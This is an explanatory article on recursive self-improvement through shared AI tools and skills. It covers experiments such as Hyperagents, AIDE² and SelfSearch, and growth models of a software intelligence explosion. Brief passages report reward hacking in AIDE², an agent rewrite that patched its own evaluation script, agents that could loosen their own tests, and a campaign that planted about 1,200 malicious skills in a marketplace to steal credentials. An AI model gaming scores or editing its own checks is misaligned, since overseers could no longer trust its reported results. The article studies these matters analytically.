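# Recursive self-improvement through reusable tools: how AI-written code and findings become inputs to later AI systems

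## How work done by AI systems becomes input to later ones

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes improvements that help produce further improvements. Writers on the subject have usually pictured a single program that redesigns itself, but AI systems can also improve by reusing work that earlier systems left in ordinary files. AI systems write code, instructions and research findings, they or the people who run them store this material, and later systems find it and build on it. If the later systems do better work as a result and store that work in turn, gains can accumulate without any change to the underlying AI model.

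The idea is older than language models, but most of the research is very recent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on or related to agent libraries that change with use. Two date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

### Models, agents and what they store

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and stops after answering one prompt. It can write a request to run a program, but other software has to run the program.

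That other software is the harness. It gives the model instructions, tools and memory, runs each action the model requests, and returns the result as new text, which the model reads before requesting the next action. The model and harness together make an agent. Some engineers call all or part of the harness a "scaffold". According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a company that tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the model working together. The same weights can therefore score higher after somebody improves the harness.

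A tool is a piece of code that an agent can call to do a defined job, such as searching the web or writing a file. A skill is a stored procedure for a whole kind of task, usually a text file named SKILL.md, which may come with scripts. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a skill as four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, which an agent needs in order to tell when to use it. π is the procedure itself. T is the condition for being finished, so that whatever called the skill can continue. R is the interface through which the skill is called, consisting of a name, the inputs and what comes back. Skills differ from plans, which an agent normally makes for one session and then drops, and from memories of past events, which record what happened rather than how to act.

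A repository, finally, is any store from which more than one agent or person can take code, skills or findings.

Without storage, agents forget what they have worked out. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same type of bug a hundred times and approaches the next case as if it were new. Its earlier fixes were in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, which is lost when the session ends.

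### Six steps from one agent's work to another's

Jiang and colleagues divide the life of a skill into seven stages, and Li divides it into eight. Six steps cover what has to happen for code, skills or findings to become input to later AI systems.

1. An agent produces something.
2. A verifier (a test, a proof checker or a reviewer) checks it.
3. The agent, or a person, stores or publishes it.
4. A later agent finds it.
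5. That agent uses it instead of producing the same thing again.
6. That agent stores its own result, where others can find it in turn.

In an invented example, an agent has to add up monthly rainfall from forty weather stations, whose files write dates in three different ways. It writes a short script, `fixdates`, that converts every date to one standard form. It tests the script on 200 rows with known answers, and 12 come out wrong because the script swaps the day and month, reading 3 April as 4 March. The agent adds a rule that looks up each station's country, and all 200 rows pass. It saves the script to its institute's shared repository with a one-line description. Three weeks later, a second agent working on river levels searches the repository for "dates", finds the script and runs it on its own files. It then writes a script that matches rainfall to river levels day by day, checks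 it, and saves it beside the first, and a third agent starts with both scripts when it has to forecast floods.

This chain of reuse breaks easily. The first agent could have corrected the odd rows by hand, leaving no script to keep. It could have left the script in a temporary folder that disappeared with the session, or described it as "helper functions", so that the second agent's search missed it. The second agent could have found the script and written its own anyway. If the second agent had thrown away its matching script, reuse would have happened only once.

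Unlike the other steps, checking can go wrong in two ways. A check that is too strict rejects a good script, which stops the chain. If the check is too lax, the April–March mistake gets into the repository. Later systems still copy the script, but their work doesn't improve, because the mistake carries over into the river data and the flood forecast.

Because each step depends on the one before, the process can lose most of what goes into it even if every step is fairly reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps goes right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Then only about 26% of items get through all six, since 0.8 to the sixth power is about 0.26.

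Working systems already automate much of the writing and checking of skills. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), an agent writes a skill and tests it in an isolated sandbox, where faulty code can do no harm. If the test fails, the agent reads the error log, patches the skill and tests it again. When a skill has no tests, as with text-only skills, the system relies on weaker evidence, such as feedback from the task that led to the skill. People also have trouble checking the skills they write. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports that most skill authors are experts in their own subject, not engineers, and have no good way to tell whether an edit helped, whether the agent uses the skill at the right times, or whether a change of model has broken it.

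This differs from ordinary trial and error because the results are stored. Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguishes the two by their effect on the next task. An agent that edits its code and reruns a test improves one output but starts the next task unchanged, while an agent that adds a tool or records a skill changes the system that future tasks will run through. Such a change is recursive only if it also makes later improvements easier to produce.

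### Three routes into a later system

A later agent can run stored work as code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill for handling PDF files that includes a Python script for extracting every field in a form. The agent can run the script without reading either the script or the PDF into its context window, so even a long script takes up almost none of that window. The script also gives the same output each time for the same input, which isn't guaranteed when a model works the problem out afresh.

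An agent can also read stored work as text. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed and then released as an open standard, an agent loads only the name and description of each skill at startup. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md file, and it opens any further files only as it needs them. The PDF skill, for instance, keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file. An agent can therefore have many skills available while using little context, but whether it finds the right one depends on a sentence or two of description. Agents can use each other's research findings in the same way, by reading the write-ups. How useful the text is depends on the model reading it, and every page takes up room in the context window.

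The third route is training. A developer collects code, text or records of agents at work, and uses them to set the weights of a new model or adjust those of an existing one. In the common form that Hugging Face describes, training software runs an agent through many tasks, scores each run and updates the weights based on the scores. Li uses "distillation" to mean moving stored procedures into slower stores such as model weights. Training takes far longer than editing a file, but the later agent no longer has to look up what the model learned, because it is present in every session.

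The routes also differ in which models can use the result. In Li's comparison, code works with any model that can call the same software environment, and written instructions move between models fairly freely, but a skill stored in weights works only with a compatible base model. People can also read and correct code and instructions, whereas they can't open a set of weights and fix one line. A single item may take all three routes. Other agents could run `fixdates` or read it as an example of how to handle dates, and agents built years later could descend from a model trained on it.

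### Private and public stores

Some stores serve one agent. Voyager, a 2023 system that played the video game Minecraft, kept a library of code for things it had learned to do and used it in later tasks. Pi, a harness that Schmid describes, comes with four built-in tools and automatically loads extensions from a particular folder. An agent can write an extension, reload, and continue working with the new tool. A company's codebase is a larger private store, shared by the agents and employees who have access to it.

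Public stores include open code repositories and marketplaces where people exchange skills. A common format lets a skill written for one company's product work in another's. When Anthropic published its format as a standard in December 2025, it said it hoped agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Anyone can contribute to public stores, including attackers. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in one marketplace to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

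Whether a codebase is public or private affects how far an improvement to it can spread and how much outsiders can know about it. An improvement in a private codebase may help thousands of agents at one company but none elsewhere. Researchers can count what is in public repositories, but for private ones they mostly depend on what companies choose to report.

### Early history

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion", in a passage that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Many people have since disputed that conclusion. The argument does not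 establish how much better each new design would be than the last, or how long it would take.

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse, had by then been thinking for years about a version of recursive self-improvement that included people. In *Bootstrapping our collective IQ and aerospace industry*, Engelbart (1999) traced the idea to 1951, when he saw that people might work with computers through screens. Some years later he added that they could use this new capability to improve the process of improvement itself, which he called bootstrapping. *Doug Engelbart's Design for Knowledge-Based Organizations* (Seybold, 1992) summarized this as "getting better at getting better".

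In *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2003) sorted an organisation's work into three levels. A is its main business, B is the effort to do A better, and C is the effort to do B better. A gain at C makes B more productive, which makes A more productive, so he expected gains to grow somewhat like compound interest. He also thought that rivals could safely share work at level C, and gave as an example the US Defense Department's fairly small investment in what became the Internet.

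Engelbart's team built tools partly to build better tools, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. In *Engelbart as UberTool?*, the economist Robin Hanson took this history as evidence against the idea that a small group could get far ahead of others by using tools to improve tools, because Engelbart's tools had not made his own team radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

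Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, drew a different lesson in his reply to Hanson, which was that Engelbart's tools did not change the user's brain. If the mechanical side of writing is only a tenth of the labour Engelbart assumed, a hoped-for gain of 20% becomes 2%. Yudkowsky had coined the term "seed AI" for a system without that limit. Alignment Forum's *Recursive self improvement* defines seed AIs as systems designed to use recursive self-improvement as their main way of gaining intelligence, and adds that it would be harder for architectures not designed for it, such as neural networks.

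### One program or many contributors

Today's language models are neural networks, whose weights are numbers that no programmer wrote. An agent cannot edit these weights as it would a script, but it can edit the files around them. Improvement through shared tools therefore differs from a program rewriting itself mainly because the changes are made to the shared store of tools. The agent that benefits from a change may not be the one that made it, and may run on another company's model.

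Yudkowsky described two extremes. In the first, AI systems differ so much that none can use the code that improves another, the leading projects keep their research secret, and one system pulls far ahead of the rest. In the second, systems are similar enough to trade code tweaks and algorithms freely, so most of the improvement in any one system comes from outside it and none can pull far ahead. He expected something nearer the first, though he granted that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their authors shared improvements. Private company codebases fit the first extreme, while shared skill formats and public repositories fit the second.

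Hanson's diagnosis of Engelbart's failure is fairly encouraging for shared tools, since many agents could in principle supply the thousands of small insights that one team could not. Yudkowsky's objection still has force, though, because `fixdates` takes over fixing dates but doesn't improve the model's judgement about which rivers to study. Without retraining, that judgement can improve only as much as better instructions and information allow.

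## What makes improvement through reuse recursive, and how to test for it

A repository of scripts like `fixdates` could grow for years, and make agents more useful every month, without any agent getting better at writing scripts. Whether this counts as "recursive self-improvement" depends partly on the definition and partly on questions that experiments can settle. As Weng (2026) notes in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky used the phrase in 2008 for an AI that applies its intelligence to the machinery producing that intelligence. Researchers now also use it for systems that don't necessarily do this.

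### Four kinds of improvement

Four different things often go by the same name, and the rainfall example includes two of them. The agent retried a task when it corrected its script, and kept a change for later tasks when it saved the corrected version. The third is accumulating changes, which the institute's agents would do if they kept saving scripts until the repository held two hundred of them.

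Improvement through reuse is recursive only when it makes agents better at making changes. Suppose one agent writes a tool that takes any new script and generates awkward test rows for it, with known answers. Every script that agents write from then on is more likely to be right, so the tool improves the process that produces scripts.

In their survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) write one round of improvement as Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ). X is whatever is being changed, Φ is the feedback, and k counts versions. I is the improver, which proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes. If people write the improver once and leave it alone, I stays the same in every round, however much X improves. The process is recursive only if the improver changes too.

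A rising score can't show that the improver itself has improved. Suppose a fixed improver adds 2 points per round. After ten rounds, the agent is 20 points better through accumulation alone. If each round also made the improver 10% more productive, the total would be about 32 points, but a fixed improver that added 3.2 points per round would reach the same total. The shape of the curve is not much better evidence, because the tasks that remain unsolved tend to be the hard ones, so even an improver that is getting better may add less each round.

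Authors also disagree about how strictly to define "recursive". *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) distinguishes adapting within a task (Level 1), updates by a fixed updater (Level 2) and updates by an updater that the agent has itself revised (Level 3). Level 3 requires the agent to use the revised updater, but the revision doesn't have to be an improvement. Wen's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) is stricter, requiring that gains increase the capacity to produce further gains. An agent that made its updater worse and then used it would reach Level 3 but wouldn't meet Wen's definition. The stricter definition is the useful one here, because gains compound only if the improver gets better.

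### Where the improver and the standard of success sit

Generalized policy iteration is a standard account in reinforcement learning of programs that alternate between evaluating their behaviour and improving it. It covers cases in which both the rule for improving and the basis for evaluating lie outside the agent. *Generalized Agent Iteration* (Yuan, 2026) extends it to recursive self-improvement with two questions about any system: whether the improver is part of the agent, and whether the standard of success rests on something outside the agent.

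The first question separates recursive self-improvement from classical self-improvement. The second sorts systems into "anchored", "goal drift" and "fully self-referential". An anchored system is judged against an outside standard. This matters because a system that sets its own standard can score higher without improving. If the rainfall agents wrote their own tests and gradually loosened them, the pass rate would rise while the scripts got worse.

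*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) requires experiments to use an independent evaluator, meaning a set of tasks and a scoring criterion that the improvement procedure "cannot read, train on, or modify". It also defines an inherited change as one that the procedure keeps based on evidence from experience and that later generations start from.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), an earlier paper with the same main title as Wen's survey, reserves "open-ended" recursion for systems that also change their own criteria of improvement and have no fixed external anchor. It classes improvement against a fixed outside evaluator as bounded self-refinement. None of the systems described below would count as open-ended by this definition. Once a system changes its criteria, though, scores from different rounds no longer measure the same thing. A researcher can avoid this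 problem by letting the system revise its own criteria while scoring it on separate tasks that it can't alter.

### Comparing a changing improver with a fixed one

The decisive test of recursion is to run the process twice from the same starting agent, with the same model and budget. In one run, each new version of the agent becomes the improver, while in the other the original improver makes every change. Changes accumulate in both runs, so any reliable difference between the final agents comes from letting the improver change.

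*RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for self-improving agents, allows a comparison between two configurations. In "Self", the evolving agent produces its own next update, and in "Teacher", a fixed outside improver does. If the teacher is much stronger than the agent it updates, the comparison shows whether self-improvement can compete with expert help, but not whether the improver has got better. To test for that improvement, the cleanest control is a teacher fixed as the agent's own first version.

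Researchers can also freeze the improver that a run has produced, then give it and the original improver the same new job. This measures the improver's skill directly, and the job can come from a field that neither has worked in.

In either form, the final scores have to come from tasks that were not used to choose the changes. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) describes a method for stopping agents from tailoring their harnesses to the tasks they practise on. Even with this method, the gains were up to 14.1 points on the tasks used for selection and only up to 4.7 on five other benchmarks. The comparison also needs several runs on each side, because a search that tries changes at random can produce quite different results from one run to the next.

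### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the rewrite was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, relied on tests instead. It started with one coding agent that wrote modified versions of itself. The system scored each version on coding tasks and archived the versions so that later rounds could branch from any promising ancestor, not just the latest.

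Its results appear in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which builds on it. On a 50-task subset of Polyglot, a coding benchmark, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark, which consists mostly of tasks the agents had not seen, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains are clear evidence that changes were kept and accumulated.

The evidence for recursion is more indirect. The agent edited its own code, but people wrote the procedure that analyzed the test results and selected what the agent should work on, and no agent could alter that procedure. Zhang and colleagues argue that the system could still improve at improving, because solving the benchmark and modifying an agent are both coding tasks. That is plausible, but it depends on the two tasks needing the same skills. To use their example, an agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing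 its own code as a result.

Outside coding, the system's median score was zero both at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and at designing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour during training. After people rewrote the fixed procedure for each field, the scores rose to 0.590 and 0.348. Zhang and colleagues then had agents from these customised runs try to produce better graders in a third field, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The median gain after 50 rounds was zero.

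### Hyperagents and improvement in a new field

*Hyperagents*, which first appeared in March 2026, made the improver editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The model's weights, the scoring and the rule for choosing which ancestors to branch from stay fixed. In Yuan's terms, the agent contains the improver but not the standard.

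Zhang and colleagues ran the fixed-improver test five times per method, for 100 rounds each. With an editable meta agent, the median score on unseen tasks was 0.710 for predicting paper acceptance and 0.372 for robot rewards. With the meta agent frozen in its original form, the medians were 0.0 and 0.213. Both differences were statistically significant.

The size of the first gap should be interpreted cautiously. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning to produce the right one. The frozen meta agent usually failed to fix this problem. The experiment therefore shows that the editable version could repair a badly equipped agent far more reliably than the frozen one, but not that it could keep improving a good agent.

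They next tested whether the skill of improving carries over to another field. They took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for olympiad mathematics. The measure, called improvement@50, is the gain in test score from the starting task agent to the best one produced. Because the transferred program contains both a meta agent and a task agent, they also moved each part separately:

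| What moved to the new field | Median improvement@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is good evidence of the fourth kind of improvement, because the transferred task agents were initially useless at grading mathematics, yet the frozen meta agents still produced much better graders than the original meta agent could.

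The code suggests how the earlier runs helped with mathematics. In those runs, hyperagents had built a tracker that recorded scores across generations and computed whether they were rising, and a memory for storing diagnoses and plans. In one entry, they noted that generation 55 had the best accuracy at paper review but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was better balanced, and they proposed combining the two. In a later entry, they noted that generation 66 had accepted too many papers, at 94%. Notes like these are useful for improving almost anything, so it makes sense that they helped with mathematics too.

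The advantage mostly disappeared when both groups of runs had more time. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, the median score was 0.640 for runs that started with a transferred hyperagent and 0.610 for runs that started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience gave runs a faster start and perhaps a slightly better final score. A human-designed grader scored 0.670 on the same test. Starting from that grader and a transferred meta agent, the system reached 0.700 on this test and raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

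Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Wen takes a similar view of the field as a whole, concluding that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

In July 2026 the company Weco AI announced AIDE², a system for improving AI research agents. The newsletter The Innermost Loop, in *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), called the result "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement". Weco's researchers gave a fuller account in September.

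*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a measure of success, and spends a fixed budget trying to improve the code. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The system grades each rewrite on data that the research agent never sees, and keeps it only if the grade beats the best so far.

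An eight-day run without human help produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The production agent that Weco's engineers developed over two years had a grade of 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. On four benchmarks that had no influence on the run, the final agent matched or beat the production agent. One was weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks.

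The improvements were sensible engineering. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put the whole history of its attempts into each prompt. The final agent divided its attempts among five strategies and gave the model short summaries, which cut the typical prompt to about a fiftieth of its former length on two of the benchmarks. Reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure, also fell from 55% to 32% on a separate set of tasks.

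All of this is accumulation, because Weco's production agent ran the outer loop from beginning to end and none of the seven accepted rewrites replaced it as the improver. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits, which is a weaker condition than requiring the improver itself to get better. The rewrites were accepted at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. They did not come faster as the run went on, and with an unchanging improver there was no particular reason to expect them to.

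Srikanth and colleagues then tested for the stronger condition with what they call the ignition test. They promoted the agent from step 47 to the outer loop and compared it with the production agent in the same role. Each had three runs of 50 steps, and both began by rewriting the same research agent. The promoted agent's final grade averaged 0.780, and the production agent's averaged 0.782. The promoted agent reached its final range after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but they regard the result as inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also lists the question as unresolved.

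A tie against this opponent still suggests that an agent that software had largely rewritten could do the improver's job about as well as one that engineers had refined for two years. It gives little evidence of whether the five rewrites accepted by step 47 had made the agent a better improver than it was at the start, because the starting agent never took a turn in the outer loop. Comparing the rewritten agent with the starting one would be closer to the cleanest form of the test. Srikanth and colleagues say that more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

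The scoring script for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was harmless and probably helpful. But it bears on Yuan's second question because it means that a rewrite could affect part of the evaluation, which a strict outside standard would rule out.

### SelfSearch: improvement without a benchmark

The systems above all use task scores to decide which changes to build on. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) leaves scores out of the search. Its agent edits a copy of its own instructions, tools and code, guided by records of earlier attempts to do the same. Each record contains the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results, and its edits. The edited copy then becomes the improver for the next generation. The same agent also does ordinary tasks, so it can use tools it built for self-modification in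 other work.

The search ran for ten generations in two lineages. The "capability" lineage was told to find limitations and build reusable tools to overcome them, and the "adaptive" lineage was told to get better at changing course when a plan failed. Each lineage could read both lineages' records from the previous generation, so discoveries could pass between them. The agents could run local checks on their edits but saw no benchmark tasks or results. The model's weights and the software that ran the agent stayed fixed. In Yuan's terms, the improver is inside the agent. The standard during the search is mostly the agent's own judgement, guided by a prompt that people wrote, and the outside standard is applied only afterwards.

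Yang and colleagues did this once with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and once with DeepSeek's V4 models. The searches cost $6.52 and $4.03, respectively. The final agents, averaged over the two lineages, beat the initial agent on all three benchmarks with both model families. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where the GPT capability agent solved 49 tasks, up from 39. The only decline was on a multilingual coding benchmark, where the DeepSeek capability agent solved slightly fewer tasks than the initial agent.

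For the fixed-improver test, they had the initial agent make every edit in all ten generations, while the edits themselves still accumulated. In another variant the improver could change but had no access to earlier records. They scored the final agents on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real problems in open-source software. Converted from percentages, the numbers of solved tasks were:

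| Method | GPT, capability | GPT, adaptive | GPT, mean | DeepSeek, capability | DeepSeek, adaptive | DeepSeek, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 90 | 90 | 90 (75.0%) | 98 | 98 | 98 (81.7%) |
| No earlier records | 90 | 88 | 89 (74.2%) | 99 | 102 | 100.5 (83.8%) |
| Fixed improver | 88 | 91 | 89.5 (74.6%) | 99 | 102 | 100.5 (83.8%) |
| Full method | 93 | 90 | 91.5 (76.2%) | 104 | 104 | 104 (86.7%) |

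The changing improver is therefore ahead of the fixed one by 2 tasks out of 120 with GPT and by 3.5 with DeepSeek. In the GPT adaptive lineage, the fixed improver is ahead by 1 task.

Gaps this small could easily be luck. Yang and colleagues report how many tasks the initial and final agents both solved, so we can work out how often they differed. With DeepSeek, each final agent solved 9 tasks that the initial agent missed, and missed 3 that the initial agent solved. If two agents were equally good and each disagreement were equally likely to favor either one, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time. So on these tasks alone, even the 6-task lead over the initial agent is weak evidence of improvement.

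The 2-task and 3.5-task gaps are weaker still. When two equally good agents disagree on 12 tasks, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √12, or about 3.5 tasks. If the agents kept disagreeing on one task in ten, it would take about 470 tasks for the DeepSeek gap to reach two standard deviations, and about 1,440 for the GPT gap.

A larger benchmark would also show only whether these particular agents differ. Each version of the search ran once per model family, so the results can't show how much a second run would vary, and Yang and colleagues leave this to further work. The results from the two families do point in the same direction, which adds a little support. SelfSearch shows that agents can keep and accumulate useful changes without benchmark feedback, but its scores only suggest that agents become better at making changes.

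### What SelfSearch's agents did with their tools

In generation 5, the DeepSeek adaptive agent shortened its search results by keeping only the beginning and end of each long line, which could hide a match in the middle. The capability agent, from a separate lineage, read the record of that edit and built a version that centred each excerpt on the match. In generation 7, the adaptive agent reproduced the fault and adopted the repair, so its lineage got back an improved version of its own edit.

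Yang and colleagues also checked how often the final agents used these tools on 269 later tasks. The GPT agents used their text search on 8.6% of tasks and the DeepSeek agents on 23.6%. Both used a tool for viewing a chosen range of lines more often, GPT on 40.3% of tasks and DeepSeek on 33.8%. Every final agent used the most popular tool, a simple one for replacing an exact piece of text, on more than 70% of tasks.

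The GPT agents' trajectory reader, which they used to inspect the records of earlier edits, is the clearest example in SelfSearch of a tool for making better changes. The adaptive lineage built it in generation 6, the capability lineage copied it in generation 7, and both spent the last three generations mainly refining it. It was useful during the search, when the adaptive agent used it to study the other lineage's text search before copying that text search. The agents never used the reader on ordinary tasks because they had no reason to.

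The DeepSeek agents never built such a reader, and they gained more on SWE-bench Verified. The prompts may have contributed to this, because the GPT agents' stated goal was to get better at improving agents, while the DeepSeek agents' goal put solving tasks first.

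## The argument that reusable tools speed up progress

Experiments on systems such as SelfSearch follow a few agents over a limited number of rounds. They can't show what would happen if thousands of agents kept adding to a shared stock of tools for years. Claims about that depend on an argument, much of it from the economics of innovation, about how a growing stock of tools affects the speed at which new ones appear. It has four premises, and each has a possible finding that would refute it:

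| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents produce items worth keeping. | Agents with access to the stored items do no better than the same agents without them. |
| 2. Later agents find the items and use them. | Agents mostly write again what the repository already contains. |
| 3. A larger stock makes it easier to produce further items. | With the same model and budget, agents that start with a large stock produce new items no faster than agents that start with a small one. |
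| 4. This gain outruns diminishing returns and bottlenecks. | With the same people and computers throughout, each doubling in the quality of software takes longer than the last. |

If only the first two premises are true, each agent saves some work and progress is somewhat faster, as it would be if everybody bought a better computer. If the third is also true, the stock contributes to its own growth, but that growth may still slow down. Only the fourth premise implies that progress keeps accelerating, so even strong evidence that agents reuse tools isn't evidence of acceleration. The hyperagents' transferred tools, for example, gave new runs a head start but no clear lasting advantage.

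### A growth model

Economists often describe technological progress with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's work in 1995, and several researchers have applied it to AI. Let A be the level of software, which here means everything that makes AI systems better apart from hardware. Let R be the research input, the amount of work that people or agents put into improving software. Then

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

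The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves, and c is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. When ten agents each write their own version of `fixdates`, they do only one agent's worth of useful work, and reuse avoids that duplication.

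The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, doubling A would double the speed of improvement, so a constant research effort would improve software by the same percentage every year. If β is between 0 and 1, a larger A still speeds up improvement, but not by enough to maintain that percentage. If β is above 1, improvement slows even in absolute terms as A grows.

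Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · R^λ · A^(−β). If R stays constant, the rate falls as A rises, and each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. Companies can offset the slowdown by hiring, but they have to keep hiring more people to maintain the same growth rate.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many agents, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting R = kA gives a growth rate of c · k^λ · A^(λ−β), which rises with A if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so doubling times shrink if r is above 1 and grow if it is below 1.

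For illustration, take β = 0.5 and suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months in every case:

| Who does the research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant number of people | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| AI, with r = 0.8 | 12 months | 12.9 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| AI, with r = 1.2 | 12 months | 11.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 |

Feedback from AI makes a large difference even when r is below 1. But cases just above and just below that threshold look similar for years, so a company could have trouble telling which one it was in.

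In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with imaginary agents that write research papers. One agent writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two agents. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of agents grows faster than the number of papers needed.

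Taken literally, that second case implies infinitely many doublings in eight months. Software must have some limit, so r must eventually fall. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, compare these shortening doubling times with those of the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. They expect any such acceleration to be part of an S-shaped curve.

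### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. When software grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of research input (R) must equal β times the growth rate of software (A), so r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research input. If software doubles every year while the research workforce doubles every two years, r is 2.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them from the research group Epoch AI. The central values were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for gains that these measures don't capture, such as new abilities, they settled on a range of about 1 to 4. Computing power was also growing during this period and may have contributed to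 the gains, so they lowered their range to between 0.5 and 2 for progress on fixed hardware.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and the chance that progress would accelerate at first at 60%. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compared growth in the efficiency of AI software, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in laboratory staff, about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

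The ranges all include 1, so these estimates don't settle whether progress would accelerate. Their rough agreement isn't very reassuring either, since they draw on some of the same Epoch data. The four estimates of yearly efficiency growth that Tadepalli pooled run from 0.09 to 1.17 on that logarithmic scale. Using only the lowest would make r about 0.1, and using only the highest would make it about 1.4.

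In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) restated the condition in terms companies could measure. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They roughly calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the recent figure at about 9%, based on employees' probably inflated estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and they think it is rising.

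Software can improve dramatically within a year even if r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Progress then slows steadily, with the next four doublings taking 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about thirtyfold in slightly under a year.

### How much of this applies to a tool library

A shared library of tools is one part of A, along with model design, training methods and data. Most estimates of r come from those other parts, because researchers usually measure how much less computing a newer model needs to reach a fixed score. An r of 1.2 for software as a whole therefore doesn't mean that a tool library alone could sustain acceleration.

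Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the strengths of its steps, and the same method works for a library. Suppose, hypothetically, that doubling the library raises the overall level of software by only 15%. The agents' research capacity then also rises by 15% instead of doubling. If λ and β are the same for the library as for other software, λ/β would have to exceed about 5, rather than 1, for the library alone to drive acceleration.

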